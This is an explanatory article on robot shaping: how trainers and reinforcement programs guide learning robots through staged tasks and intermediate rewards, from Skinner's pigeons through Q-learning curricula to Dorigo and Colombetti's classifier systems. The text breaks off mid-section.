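# Robot shaping: how a trainer guides a learning robot, and what should be designed rather than learned

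## What is shaping, and why would a robot need it?

Shaping is a way of training a learner toward a target behaviour through intermediate steps that a trainer chooses. The trainer may reward partial progress, set an easier version of the task first, or suggest what to try. Psychologists developed the method with animals in the 1940s, and by the 1990s robot researchers were using it on machines that learn by trial and error. In robotics, the trainer may be a person who watches the robot and responds as it moves, or a program that a person wrote beforehand to do this.

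*Robot shaping* (2000), a page by the University of Edinburgh's Mobile Robotics Research Group, attributes interest in shaping to two problems. People find it hard to design a robot's behaviour by hand from scratch, and automatic methods such as learning or evolution do not scale up to complicated tasks. So in shaping, a person supplies some knowledge of how to go about the task, and the learning algorithm works out the details.

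### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the robot is in some state (for example, its position and sensor readings). It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The task reward is the reward that defines success at the target task. A robot that has to carry a puck to a bin might get a task reward of 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step.

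A reward covers only one moment, so the robot also needs an estimate of the rewards that will follow. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there on under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $s$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^s$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a delivery nine steps away is multiplied by about 0.39.

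Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn such values. The robot keeps a table with one number, $Q(x,a)$, for every state $x$ and action $a$. The number estimates the discounted reward the robot will collect if it takes $a$ in $x$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the robot changes one entry, by a rule that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, write in essentially this form:

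$$Q_{\text{new}}(x,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(x,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\text{old}}(y,b)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot has just received, $y$ is the state it has reached, and $b$ runs over the actions it could take there. The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves toward the new estimate. Once the table is accurate, the robot only has to take the action with the highest entry. It doesn't need a map or a model of its world at any stage.

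Watkins and Dayan proved that the table's entries converge to the correct values with probability 1. The proof assumes that the values are stored in a look-up table, rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. These conditions are hard for a physical robot to meet, because even eight distance sensors, each read to ten levels, give a hundred million possible readings.

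### The trouble with a late reward

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step offers four actions, and only one of the four is right. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the task reward comes only after the tenth right choice. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Every reward before the first success is 0. If the table of Q-values also starts at 0, the Q-learning update leaves it unchanged, so the robot learns nothing until it first succeeds.

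If a trainer also rewards the robot for getting through the first five steps, the robot will earn that reward by random choice about once in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ attempts. If it then retains those steps and searches only over the last five, it needs about another 1,024 attempts, for an average total of about 2,048 instead of a million. The unaided robot needs so many more because it has to get both halves right in the same attempt, so the odds multiply.

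The example overstates the benefit of shaping in some respects. It assumes that the halfway point lies on the way to the goal, that the trainer can recognise it, and that the robot masters each half after a single success and never forgets it. It also understates how well a robot would do without shaping, because most real tasks have many routes to success and most wrong moves can be undone. The factor of 512 therefore doesn't predict the gain for any real robot. But the number of attempts needed by blind search still grows exponentially with the number of steps between rewards. Cutting the task into ten one-step stages would bring the average down to 40 attempts, but the trainer would then have to recognise the right action at every step, and would have more or less solved the task already.

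After its first success, the robot has to distribute credit for the reward among the ten choices that led to it. This is known as the credit-assignment problem, and Q-learning solves it slowly. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first success raises the entry for the tenth step from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the other nine at 0, because each of those steps led to a state that had no value yet. The next time the robot completes the ninth step, the entry for that step rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Value moves back at most one step per attempt. Meanwhile, the first nine choices are still random, so the second success is about 262,144 attempts away.

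Richard Sutton's TD($\lambda$) method, which Watkins and Dayan discuss as an extension, lets a reward adjust the estimates for many earlier steps at once, with less weight for more distant ones. This helps after the first success, but it doesn't help the robot reach that success sooner. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) likewise separates two difficulties of learning from delayed reward, which are finding any solution at all and then converging on the best one. Intermediate rewards can help with both.

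### From a pigeon to a robot

The psychologist B. F. Skinner spent the 1930s studying how reward changes the behaviour of rats, with an apparatus that handed out the rewards. He first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, according to Gail Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001). Skinner, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything that faintly resembled one, perhaps only a look at the ball, and then rewarded only closer and closer versions. Within minutes the pigeon was sending the ball into the walls. Skinner recalled that the sight impressed Breland enough to leave academic psychology and train animals commercially (*Cumulative Record*, reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation,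 2022).

Psychologists call this method shaping by successive approximations. According to Peterson, the word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *Scientific American* article *How to Teach Animals*. In it, Skinner compares the trainer to a sculptor with a lump of clay and explains how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only a turn toward the cupboard, then only a step closer, and then only movements that bring the nose near the handle. A delay of even one second destroys much of the reward's effect. Food takes too long to deliver, so the trainer first teaches the dog that a click means food and then rewards it with the click. If the trainer raises the standard too fast, the dog may go unrewarded for so long that it stops facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to reteach that step.

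Peterson suspects that Skinner had never trained a dog this way when the article came out. A writer for *LOOK* magazine was also sceptical, and brought a young Dalmatian named Agnes to Harvard for Skinner to teach to run up a wall. Skinner managed it in 20 minutes, using the photographer's flash in place of the click. Peterson acknowledges that luck helped. Dalmatians jump readily, and the stripes Skinner had taped to the wall to judge the height of each jump probably served as an unintended cue by giving the dog something to jump at.

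Robot researchers borrowed both the technique and its name. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a computational model of successive approximations on a mobile robot. The robot starts with innate behaviours, which are sequences of actions with conditions that enable them, and well-timed rewards modify those sequences. It learned several distinct tasks from one such repertoire. Others used the word more broadly. For the Edinburgh group, shaping included splitting a task into sub-tasks and directing the robot to areas worth exploring. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti gave the trainer's job to a "reinforcement program", code that monitors a robot and issues rewards and punishments.

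### Three uses of the word

In 2005, Konidaris and Barto remarked that "shaping" had become a name for a variety of methods. Three matter here, and the puck-carrying robot can illustrate each.

A trainer can lead up to a hard task through a sequence of easier ones. The robot first finds the puck right beside the bin, then across the room, then behind obstacles. Delivery earns the same reward throughout and only the conditions get harder, so the policy learned at one stage gives the robot a start on the next. A person can decide when to move on, or a program can do it once the success rate passes some threshold. Konidaris and Barto note that this method eases the robot into a single task and does not generally transfer to a different one.

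A trainer can also give feedback while the robot acts, which is the method closest to what Skinner did. A person watches, signals whether the last move was good or bad, and becomes stricter as the robot improves. The person has to recognize progress but doesn't need a formula for success. A reinforcement program can replace the person, but then somebody has to specify what counts as progress.

In the third use, a designer adds a shaping reward to the task reward before training starts, for example a small bonus whenever the robot carrying the puck gets closer to the bin. A program then applies this reward at every step, with nobody watching. According to Konidaris and Barto, such rewards take significant design effort, make the robot less autonomous, and may change which policy is best unless they meet a condition that Andrew Ng and colleagues established in 1999.

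It is easy to mistakenly apply conclusions about one kind of shaping to another. In Skinner's procedure, the trainer raises the standard for reward as the animal improves, whereas a designer's bonus usually follows a fixed formula. A proof that some bonus leaves the best policy unchanged does not cover a person who gives rewards by pressing a button and whose standards drift over an afternoon. Skinner's success with pigeons is also weak evidence that a fixed formula will work.

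### Why a real robot has less room for trial and error

If each attempt at the ten-step task takes ten seconds, a simulator running a thousand copies of the robot at once can make a million attempts in about three hours, even at real-time speed. One physical robot would need 121 days without a pause. The halfway reward would cut that to under six hours.

That gap is the main reason shaping matters more for a situated robot, one that must sense, act and learn in a real environment in real time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions to reach even a usable policy, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). The problem gets worse as the robot has more behaviours to try. Luciw and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning*, had built a system that learned sequences of behaviours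 through random exploration. They turned to shaping because, as the repertoire grew, waiting for a robot to find the right sequence by chance in the real world became impractical.

Besides taking time, random actions can break the robot, and a robot that tips over or gets stuck in a corner may need a person to reset it. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot designed for this kind of research, in which exploration must not damage the hardware and experiments should need as few human resets as possible. The platform in *Physical Atari* (2026) has a built-in reflex that responds to high motor current so that the learner cannot damage the robot, and it can run for weeks without human help. Practice also changes the conditions for further practice, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes, so returning to a usable starting state may take a separate learned skill or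 human help.

A robot also lacks the clearly distinct states that Q-learning assumes, because its sensors are noisy and two different places can produce the same readings. The world keeps changing while the robot computes its next action, and *The Open Ant* points out that standard software interfaces between learner and environment leave out this timing. In one *Physical Atari* experiment, the researchers swapped the robot's body for a second one after six hours of learning, and they found in their tests that even very small differences between two bodies can measurably change performance.

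A working robot often has several things to attend to at once, and trials used for one can't be used for the others. In *An Architecture for Behavior-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Konidaris and Hayes (2005) had a mobile robot forage for pucks in three arenas while it balanced several drives. It learned rapidly, and faster than the same robot did with a more standard reinforcement learning set-up. But they had given it a way to build a map that reduced the arena to a small set of relevant states, so it had far less to search.

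Many groups do all the learning in simulation and copy the policy to the physical robot. This often works, but the policy can exploit errors in the simulator. *The Open Ant* describes an early case in which a behaviour that earned high reward in simulation was impossible on the physical robot.

Learning on hardware has also become much faster than one would expect from the ten-step example. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a system called SERL learned assembly, cable routing and relocation tasks on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. Another system, DayDreamer, learns a model of the world from real experience and practises inside it. It had a four-legged robot standing and walking within an hour, without resets. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), Yarden As, Dhruva Tirumala and colleagues carried out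 more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot. They found that standard methods learn reliably on hardware, given the right design choices, though some common default settings do harm.

So the claim that trial and error is impractical for real robots is out of date, at least for tasks of this size. The robots still needed human help. *Physical AI* attributes their success to automated rewards, automated resets and reliable infrastructure, which engineers had to supply before training began. HIL-SERL, which the survey classifies as human-supported learning, begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person then intervenes while the robot practises.

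## How does a trainer lead a robot to a task in stages?

A trainer who works in stages has to choose what to make easier at first. When Skinner taught a dog to touch a cupboard handle, he relaxed the standard for reward. A robot's trainer can also start the robot closer to the goal, change the physics, or reward subgoals and then join them into a chain. In most robot studies of this kind, the trainer is a program following a schedule that people wrote, and those people have no further part once the robot starts moving.

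### Raising the standard and easing the physics

The simplest schedule keeps the task the same and tightens the criterion for reward. In 1980, Eckerman and colleagues trained pigeons this way by rewarding pecks anywhere in a large area, then shrinking the area to a small target. *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011) describes two properties of such schedules, which psychologists call selectivity and contact. A selective trainer rewards any attempt that meets an absolute standard. A trainer who controls contact fixes how often rewards come, for example by always rewarding the best 20 per cent of recent attempts.

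Suppose a robot is learning to park at a charger and at first stops at a random distance of up to 100 centimetres from it. If only stops within one centimetre earn a reward, the robot succeeds once in 100 attempts. If the best fifth of its attempts earn a reward instead, it gets one about every five attempts regardless of its skill, and the standard rises automatically as the robot improves. But a robot that has stopped improving then earns as many rewards as one that is still improving.

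A training program can hold to a standard and still adjust to the learner. Krueger recounts a 1989 study in which Midgley and colleagues wrote a program to train rats to push a ball into a hole. The program went back to an easier approximation of the behaviour when a rat's reward rate dropped, and let a rat skip stages if it produced a later behaviour early. It trained the rats as efficiently as a person shaping by hand. Skinner's experience in 1943 had suggested that hand shaping was faster, but that evidently depends on the program it is compared with.

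A robot trainer can make a task easier at first by changing its physics, which animal trainers mostly can't do. In the pole-balancing task, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Selfridge and colleagues (1985) had the learner practice with a light pole before a heavy one. The light pole is easier because the available force is larger relative to the mass. According to Krueger, learning both poles in this order took less time than learning the heavy pole alone.

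Recent schedules often change many things together. *Dex4D* (2026) trains a policy for handling objects with a robot hand in three stages. For the first 15,000 training steps, the hand practises only on bottles, and an attempt restarts if it strays more than 0.3 metres. For the next 10,000 steps, that limit effectively disappears, and a setting that scales the arm's speed falls from 10 to 1.5. In the last 25,000 steps, the policy must handle all the object categories, start from a higher hand position, and issue commands 5 times a second instead of 30. The extra reward for keeping the hand and fingers near the object drops to zero, and the penalty on large actions grows fivefold. The researchers fixed the stages and step counts in advance. Because so many settings change at once, it is hard to tell from the schedule which changes the policy needed.

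### Starting next to the goal

Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996), in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed only where the robot started and kept the reward and the physics the same. They wanted a small radio-controlled vehicle to shoot a ball into a goal, with a single camera as its only source of information. They classified each image by the ball's position (left, centre or right) and distance (near, medium or far), and used the same categories for the goal, plus the direction it faced. Including extra cases for a lost ball or goal, there were 319 states. Each of the two motors could run forward, run backward or stop, which gave nine actions. Scoring a goal earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0.

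They had considered a reward based on the distance to the goal. It would have made learning much quicker, but they thought it would be hard to stop the robot from settling on a poor solution. So they began with plain Q-learning in a simulator, with the robot and ball in arbitrary positions. After a week of computing, the learning had not converged. In nearly every attempt, the robot drove off the field without scoring.

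Their remedy, which they called "learning from easy missions", was to start the robot where the goal looked large in the image, then where it looked medium-sized, and finally where it looked small. The case for it is simplest on an idealised task in which the robot is $k$ steps from the goal, has $m$ actions at each step, and starts with a table of zeros. In the worst case it needs $m^k$ attempts to reach the goal at all, and that success updates only the entry for the last step. Filling in the step before takes up to $m^{k-1}$ more attempts, and so on, for a total of

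$$m^k + m^{k-1} + \dots + m.$$

If the robot starts one step from the goal instead, it needs at most $m$ attempts to find the right action. It then starts two steps away. The state one step from the goal now has a value, so the robot can learn from reaching it and needs at most another $m$ attempts. A task with $k$ steps therefore takes at most $m \times k$ attempts. With ten steps and four actions, that is 40 attempts instead of 1,398,100.

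Leading a robot to a task in stages is as quick as rewarding the right action at every step, but the trainer only has to know which situations are closer to the goal and be able to put the robot in them. Putting the robot in them takes no effort in a simulator, but in a real arena somebody has to carry it back.

The calculation assumes that the trainer knows the exact order of the states. Asada and colleagues point out that anyone who knew this order would not need learning. They instead used a rough order based on how large the goal looks, since a goal that looks larger is usually closer. In a simulated grid where a quarter of all moves failed, search time grew almost linearly with distance under this method and exponentially without it.

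For the ball-shooting task, the program moved to the second stage after about 1.5 million time steps and to the third after about 4.7 million, or roughly 14 and 43 hours of real time. The learned values were far higher than without staging. Surprisingly, they were only slightly lower when the robot never left the first stage. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having some easy starts, and little from the exact schedule afterwards.

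The team then copied the policy to the real robot. In almost 100 tests, the robot scored about 60 per cent of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than in simulation. The ball was off-balance and rolled unpredictably, and the vision system identified the state entirely correctly in only about 60 per cent of images. The robot found the ball, dribbled it and shot, although nobody had divided the task into those parts.

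Starting with easy missions let the robot learn to get a ball into a goal with little prior knowledge, but one hand-designed controller did better. It used measurements such as the camera's focal length and succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time, against 78.5 per cent for the learned policy. A student who had watched the simulated robot for a long time also wrote a short list of rules that scored about as often as the learned policy and took about 10 per cent fewer steps.

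### Signals that reward is coming

Sometimes no starting position is easy enough, because the task consists of several different actions in a fixed order. The trainer then needs a way to mark progress before the final reward. Skinner marked the dog's progress with a click. The click was a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward.

In Q-learning, the value of the next state can reinforce an action in roughly the way a trainer's click does. Suppose a robot with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 has learned that a click leads to a reward, and values the state "click heard" at 1. The first time a new action produces a click, the value of that action rises from 0 to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.45$, before the robot receives any reward. The trainer can therefore use a click to mark the exact moment that mattered. But the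 click remains effective only while rewards follow it. If they stop, its value halves with each unrewarded click and falls to about 0.03 after five clicks.

In *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, Touretzky and Saksida (1997) built a learning program around four features of animal training that they thought simple reinforcement learning lacked: conditioned reinforcers, reward rules that shift during training, explicit sequences of actions, and a way to refine the learner's set of states. They tried it on the delayed match-to-sample task, which psychologists use to study working memory in rats and monkeys. In a typical version, the animal sees a sample, such as a red light, which then goes off. After a delay, a red and a green light come on together, and the animal gets food if it chooses the colour it saw before.

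Trainers rarely begin with the full task. They usually teach the animal first that a certain sound means food, then to press a lit key, then to match a sample that is still visible, and finally to match it after a delay that gradually lengthens. Touretzky and Saksida report that, in simulation, their model also learned the task in stages, in a similar way to animals.

The task shows why the other three features matter. A robot that chooses by the current lights alone sees the same thing after a red sample as after a green one. If it always picks red, it will be right half the time, and further practice won't help. Before it can learn a different choice for each sample, it has to split the state "red and green lights" into two, one for when the sample was red and one for when it was green. It also has to look at the sample before it chooses, so the order of its actions matters too.

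Changing the rules causes problems because each new stage makes part of the old table wrong. For example, a key press that always earned food now earns it only when the colour matches. Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges applies to a fixed task, but a trainer who raises the standard keeps changing the task. With a learning rate of 0.1, an action that used to earn 1 and now earns nothing needs 22 more tries before its entry falls below 0.1. A robot that chooses the action with the highest entry will keep repeating that action until then.

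A program can shorten this by comparing recent rewards with the ones its table predicts, and clearing the affected entries when the two no longer match. It must not clear them too quickly, because a run of bad luck looks the same as a new rule. If an action is normally rewarded nine times in ten, three failures in a row happen by chance once in 1,000 cases. If it is rewarded half the time, they happen once in eight. Clearing entries also discards any that are still correct.

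The match-to-sample result comes from simulation, but Touretzky and Saksida also used the model to train a physical RWI B21, a wheeled research robot. Their comparison with animals supports the model as an account of how animals learn such tasks, but it doesn't show whether a robot trained this way would learn faster than one trained by other methods.

Luciw and colleagues compared training with and without rewards for intermediate steps. Their learner had four behaviours and had to find one rewarding five-step sequence. In one condition, a program rewarded each correct step after the first. In the other, it rewarded only the complete sequence. They ran each condition 100 times, for at most 2,000 decisions per run.

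When random exploration faded slowly, the learner first completed the sequence after an average of 401 decisions with step rewards and 597 without. This saving of a third is far smaller than the thousandfold gains predicted by idealised calculations. Step rewards made a much larger difference when exploration faded quickly, reducing the number of runs that never found the sequence from 60 in 100 to 3. A learner that soon stops experimenting needs an early reward, which the step rewards provided. The team then used the method to have a simulated mobile arm, the KUKA YouBot, pick up a yellow object and put it in a container.

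### Does shaping create behaviour or rearrange it?

Another way to shorten the search is to start with a behaviour that already does something useful. In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, the trainer's rewards edit the robot's innate behaviours. Saksida and Touretzky (1997), in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, say an edit can greatly change a behaviour's magnitude, shift its direction, or alter it in other ways. Edits can also change behaviours the robot learned earlier.

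Suppose a robot drives toward an object and stops a metre away. If the trainer rewards only the runs that end closer, an edit to this behaviour lengthens the approach. Rewarding only the runs that end to the left of the object leads to an edit that shifts the direction instead. Because the robot already approaches objects, it never has to discover by blind search that doing so is worthwhile.

Saksida and Touretzky tried this on Amelia, a B21 robot with a gripper and a colour camera. They trained it on several tasks, all variations on one innate behaviour, pursuing an object. Their model also reproduced known effects from animal training, such as bringing a behaviour under the control of a cue. According to Krueger, the trainer in some of these experiments was a person, though whether a human trainer can keep pace with a robot is disputed. Because every task was a form of pursuit, the results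 show how far one behaviour can be adapted, but not how the method would perform on a task unrelated to pursuit.

In *Shaping*, a review of animal models written partly for roboticists, Savage (2001) asks whether shaping creates new functions or only reorganises what an animal or robot could already do. Savage thinks roboticists would use shaping better if they understood how it works in animals, including how to identify the behaviour being shaped and which relations between action and reward apply at the time.

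Animal experiments give some support to both answers. Krueger describes how, once a rat has learned to press a lever, all the parts of the movement die out together when rewards stop and return together later. Before training, each part died out separately. Training therefore changes how the behaviour is organised, even if the rat could already make every one of the movements. But an animal's existing behaviour can also prevent training from working. In 1961, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland reported that they had tried to teach a raccoon to put a coin in a piggy bank. The raccoon got worse as training went on, because it would not let go of the coin and played with it instead.

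Whether shaping gives a robot new behavior depends on the size of the building blocks its designers provide. Amelia started with pursuit, and shaping varied it. Asada's vehicle learned to dribble starting from nine motor commands. The dribbling consists entirely of those commands, but it is reasonable to call it new because none of them was dribbling. With larger blocks, the robot has less to search, but its designers have already decided more about what it can learn.

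### When should a stage end?

If a trainer moves on too early, the robot stops earning rewards and has nothing to learn from. If the trainer waits too long, the robot wastes time on a problem it has solved. Asada and colleagues wrote a rule for this into their program. Let $S_k$ be the set of starting states in the current stage, and let $\Delta Q(S_k)$ be the total change in the values of those states over a set interval, which was 3,000 steps in the ball-shooting task. The program moves on when

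$$\Delta Q(S_k) < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \alpha\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\sum_{s \in S_k}\max_a Q(s,a).$$

In words, the robot has finished a stage when its estimates have almost stopped changing, relative to their size. In the grid experiment, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this meant a change of less than about 2.8 per cent. A threshold of zero would not work, because chance events keep changing the values slightly even after the robot has learned all it can. Until the robot first succeeds, both sides of the inequality are zero, so the condition is not met and the robot does not move to the next stage.

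Values can stop changing while the policy is still poor. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) describes a rule that guards against this. The researchers trained simulated robots to walk, wiggle and bob, one behaviour after another, and changed only the reward between phases. After a minimum training period, the program compared average reward in two consecutive windows. It moved to the next behaviour when the average had barely changed and was above the minimum for the current one. The program decided when to switch, but people set the order of the behaviours and checked the minimum by watching the robot move, so the decision still depended on human judgement about what counts as walking.

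A schedule can also return to an easier stage, as it did for Midgley's rats. *Psychlab* (2018), a set of psychology tests for simulated learners, lowers the difficulty by one level when the learner fails more than half of the trials at its current level. It also keeps mixing in trials from all the easier levels so that the learner doesn't forget them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives similar advice for physical tasks. A legged robot might start on level ground at modest speeds and move on to rough terrain and pushes, on a schedule that a person sets or that follows its success rate. Training should include some easy cases throughout and end with conditions that match those in which the robot will work. Otherwise the robot may do well in training but fail at the job.

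All of these rules decide when to leave a stage, but choosing the stages is harder to automate. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) nearly removes people from the training session. A second robot guides and protects a humanoid as it learns in the real world, runs the schedule, gives the rewards, detects failures and resets the humanoid afterwards. But people still had to design the stages and tune them for each task. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), learning was unstable when the robot had to balance at arbitrary points, so the researchers had it work through easier problems first.

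*AURA* (2025) automates more of the design. A language model writes the settings for each stage of a humanoid's training in simulation, including the rewards and the amount of random variation, using a description of the stage and example files from a database. The model is instructed to change only parameter values and not to add or remove parameters, so people still decide what a stage can consist of.

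Trainers, whether people or programs, have little theory to guide them in shaping. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) observe that shaping can determine whether an animal learns a task quickly, slowly or not at all, but that no theory had existed to guide the design of a shaping procedure. They begin to develop one for tasks made up of simpler parts.

### When an early stage harms a later one

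The clearest test of what can go wrong used a neural network with no robot body. *Flexible shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) studied shaping as a teacher's way of breaking a task into parts, and Krueger's thesis describes the experiments in full. The network reads a stream of symbols and answers L or R to each one. The correct answer is R for an X straight after an A if the most recent digit was 1, and for a Y straight after a B if the most recent digit was 2. Otherwise it is L. The network therefore has to remember the digit for a long time and the letter for one step. It learns from correct answers instead of rewards, so the experiment separates the effect of the stages from the problem of finding a reward.

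Krueger wrote a schedule of seven stages. In the first four, the network had to remember only the last digit, over stretches that grew from 12 symbols to 60. In the fifth, it had to output R for anything that followed an A, and in the sixth, for anything that followed a B. The seventh was the complete task. A program moved the network to the next stage once it had made no more than 5 errors in 30 consecutive epochs, where an epoch is one block of training symbols. In about 5 per cent of runs, the network did not pass a stage within 500 epochs, and Krueger left those runs out.

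Networks trained only on the complete task needed 186 epochs on average. Shaped networks needed the equivalent of 74 epochs for the first six stages and 39 for the last, a total of 113, which is about 39 per cent fewer than the unshaped networks needed. The advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. When up to 40 pairs of letters separated one digit from the next, the unshaped networks needed 715 epochs on average, while the shaped ones were hardly affected. Krueger also tried the schedule on people and found that it could improve their average final performance.

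These results depended on protecting what the network had learned. The network was a long short-term memory network, which stores information in separate memory blocks. Krueger gave it a fresh block for each new part of the task and switched off the blocks it had already used, then switched all four on for the last stage. Without this protection, the same lessons in the same order slowed learning. The last stage alone took 235 epochs, more than a network with no shaping needed for the whole task, because new learning had overwritten the old. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. Doubling the number of memory blocks reduced the last stage only to 210 epochs, and doubling it again made the result worse.

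An early stage can also affect later behaviour even when it saves time. Krueger withheld two letter pairs during training, then tested the network on them. When the missing pairs were BZ and CY, which should both get the answer L, shaped networks made more errors than unshaped ones on BZ (2.5 per cent against none) and fewer on CY (3.4 per cent against 11.4). The fifth and sixth stages had drilled the shaped networks on A and B, and they continued to give too much weight to the first letter of a pair.

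Rats can also keep movements that were rewarded early in training. Stokes and Balsam (1991) trained two groups to press a lever, first rewarding one group for rearing up and the other for poking with their noses. Both groups learned to do it, but the first still reared while pressing, even after long practice. A trainer who only counted lever presses would miss this difference. In a robot, a leftover movement could matter a good deal because it takes time and energy and may be unsafe in a setting where the robot has never practised.

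In these first experiments, Krueger decided by hand when to give the network a new block. A later version added one when the network's error rate rose suddenly, on the assumption that the task had changed. A reward learner can use the same evidence to notice that its trainer has changed the rule, but this network responds more gently, by keeping its old knowledge in a block that new learning can't change. It can then use that knowledge again when the complete task arrives.

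## How do a robot's architecture and its training affect each other?

Krueger's lessons saved time only when the network had a separate memory block for each part of the task, so the value of a training schedule depends partly on the learner's structure. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti had earlier studied this dependence in robots. In *Robot Shaping: Developing Autonomous Agents through Learning* (1994), they varied both a robot's architecture, which is the structure its controller has before training starts, and the way they trained it. They got the best results when both matched the structure of the target behaviour.

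The trainer in this work was a program that people had written beforehand. The learner was a classifier system, a set of if-then rules that changes in response to reward.

### How a classifier system learns

According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), John Holland proposed classifier systems in 1976 and settled on the standard version in 1980. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition, an action and a number called its strength. The robot's sensors encode the situation as a string of 0s and 1s. A condition is a string of the same length that can also contain the wildcard #, so 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. One rule can therefore cover many situations, while the table in Q-learning has a separate entry for each.

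At every time step, the system finds all the rules whose conditions match the input. Usually several match, and they may call for different actions. The system computes a bid for each:

$$\text{bid} = \beta \times \text{specificity} \times \text{strength}$$

Specificity is the fraction of the condition that isn't wildcards, and $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The system then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and carries out that rule's action. Strong rules usually win, but weaker ones are sometimes tried. In Holland's design, rules can also post internal messages that trigger other rules on the next step.

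Holland passed credit back to earlier rules with a procedure he named the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. The system subtracts the winning rule's bid from that rule's strength and adds it to the strength of the rule that won on the previous step. Any reward from outside goes to the rule that has just acted.

Suppose rule A always acts first, rule B acts second, and a reward of 20 follows. Both rules start with a strength of 10 and bid a tenth of their strength. On the first attempt, A gives up 1 and receives 1 from B, so it stays at 10. B gives up 1, receives the reward of 20 and ends at 29. On the second attempt, A gives up 1 again and receives 2.9 from B, which raises it to 11.9. After many attempts both strengths approach 200, where each rule gives up as much as it receives.

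Like Q-learning, the bucket brigade passes value back one step per attempt. But it doesn't reduce the value at each step, so a rule ten steps from the reward can end up as strong as the last one, and a long route looks as good as a short one. Stewart Wilson encountered this problem in 1985 with a simulated animal searching a grid for food. He later added a discount factor to the bucket brigade, which brought it close to Q-learning.

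Rewards can only strengthen rules that already exist, so a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, creates new ones. It occasionally picks two parent rules, favouring strong ones, then cuts their strings at the same point and swaps the ends. If the parents' conditions are 10#1 and 0##0 and the cut falls in the middle, the offspring's conditions are 10#0 and 0##1. The algorithm also sometimes changes a symbol at random. The new rules mostly replace weak ones, and the total number of rules stays the same.

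Bull writes that people found it difficult to get the behaviour Holland had envisaged from combining these parts, and that interest waned. *Genetic and Non-Genetic Operators in ALECSYS* (1993) lists some of the problems: a rule's rewards can oscillate, chains of rules are unstable, and the reward system is hard to balance against the genetic algorithm.

### Alecsys and its reinforcement program

Dorigo and Colombetti built Alecsys to address these problems. Shalizi (1999), in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their 1998 book, explains that they first built an improved classifier system, ICS, whose modified genetic algorithm sped up learning in practice. Alecsys is a version of ICS for parallel hardware. In most experiments it ran several classifier systems at once, each learning a different part of the task. The software ran on desktop computers connected to the robot by cable or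 modem.

*Robot Shaping: An Experiment in Behavior Engineering* (1998) describes three additions to Holland's design. An operator called mutespec makes more specific versions of rules that look useful but are too general. A quantity called energy shows when the rules' strengths have settled, so that the genetic algorithm breeds new rules only then. The third addition lets the number of rules in use vary.

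On each time step, the robot's sensors produce an input, the classifier systems choose an action, and the motors carry it out. The reinforcement program then issues a numerical reward or punishment. Alecsys adds this number to the strength of the rules that caused the move, and the bucket brigade passes part of the change back to the rules that led up to the move. To train a robot to approach a light, for example, the program could compare the brightness before and after each move, rewarding an increase and punishing a decrease.

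Shalizi reports that punishments and rewards together worked better than rewards alone. This is probably because a punishment weakens a wrong rule immediately. Without punishment, the rule loses strength only through the bids deducted when it wins, and it may have to win several more times before it becomes weak.

The reinforcement program evaluates behaviour, so in principle it doesn't matter how the controller produces that behaviour. Shalizi notes that the same program could train a neural network. But the program is only partly independent of the architecture, because a designer who splits the controller into modules usually wants to train each of them, and the program then has to take those modules into account.

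### One learner or several

Shalizi explains the book's main idea with the example of a robot that should chase a light, but run to a shelter if it hears a loud noise. A designer could build the robot's controller in any of the three ways that Dorigo and Colombetti compared.

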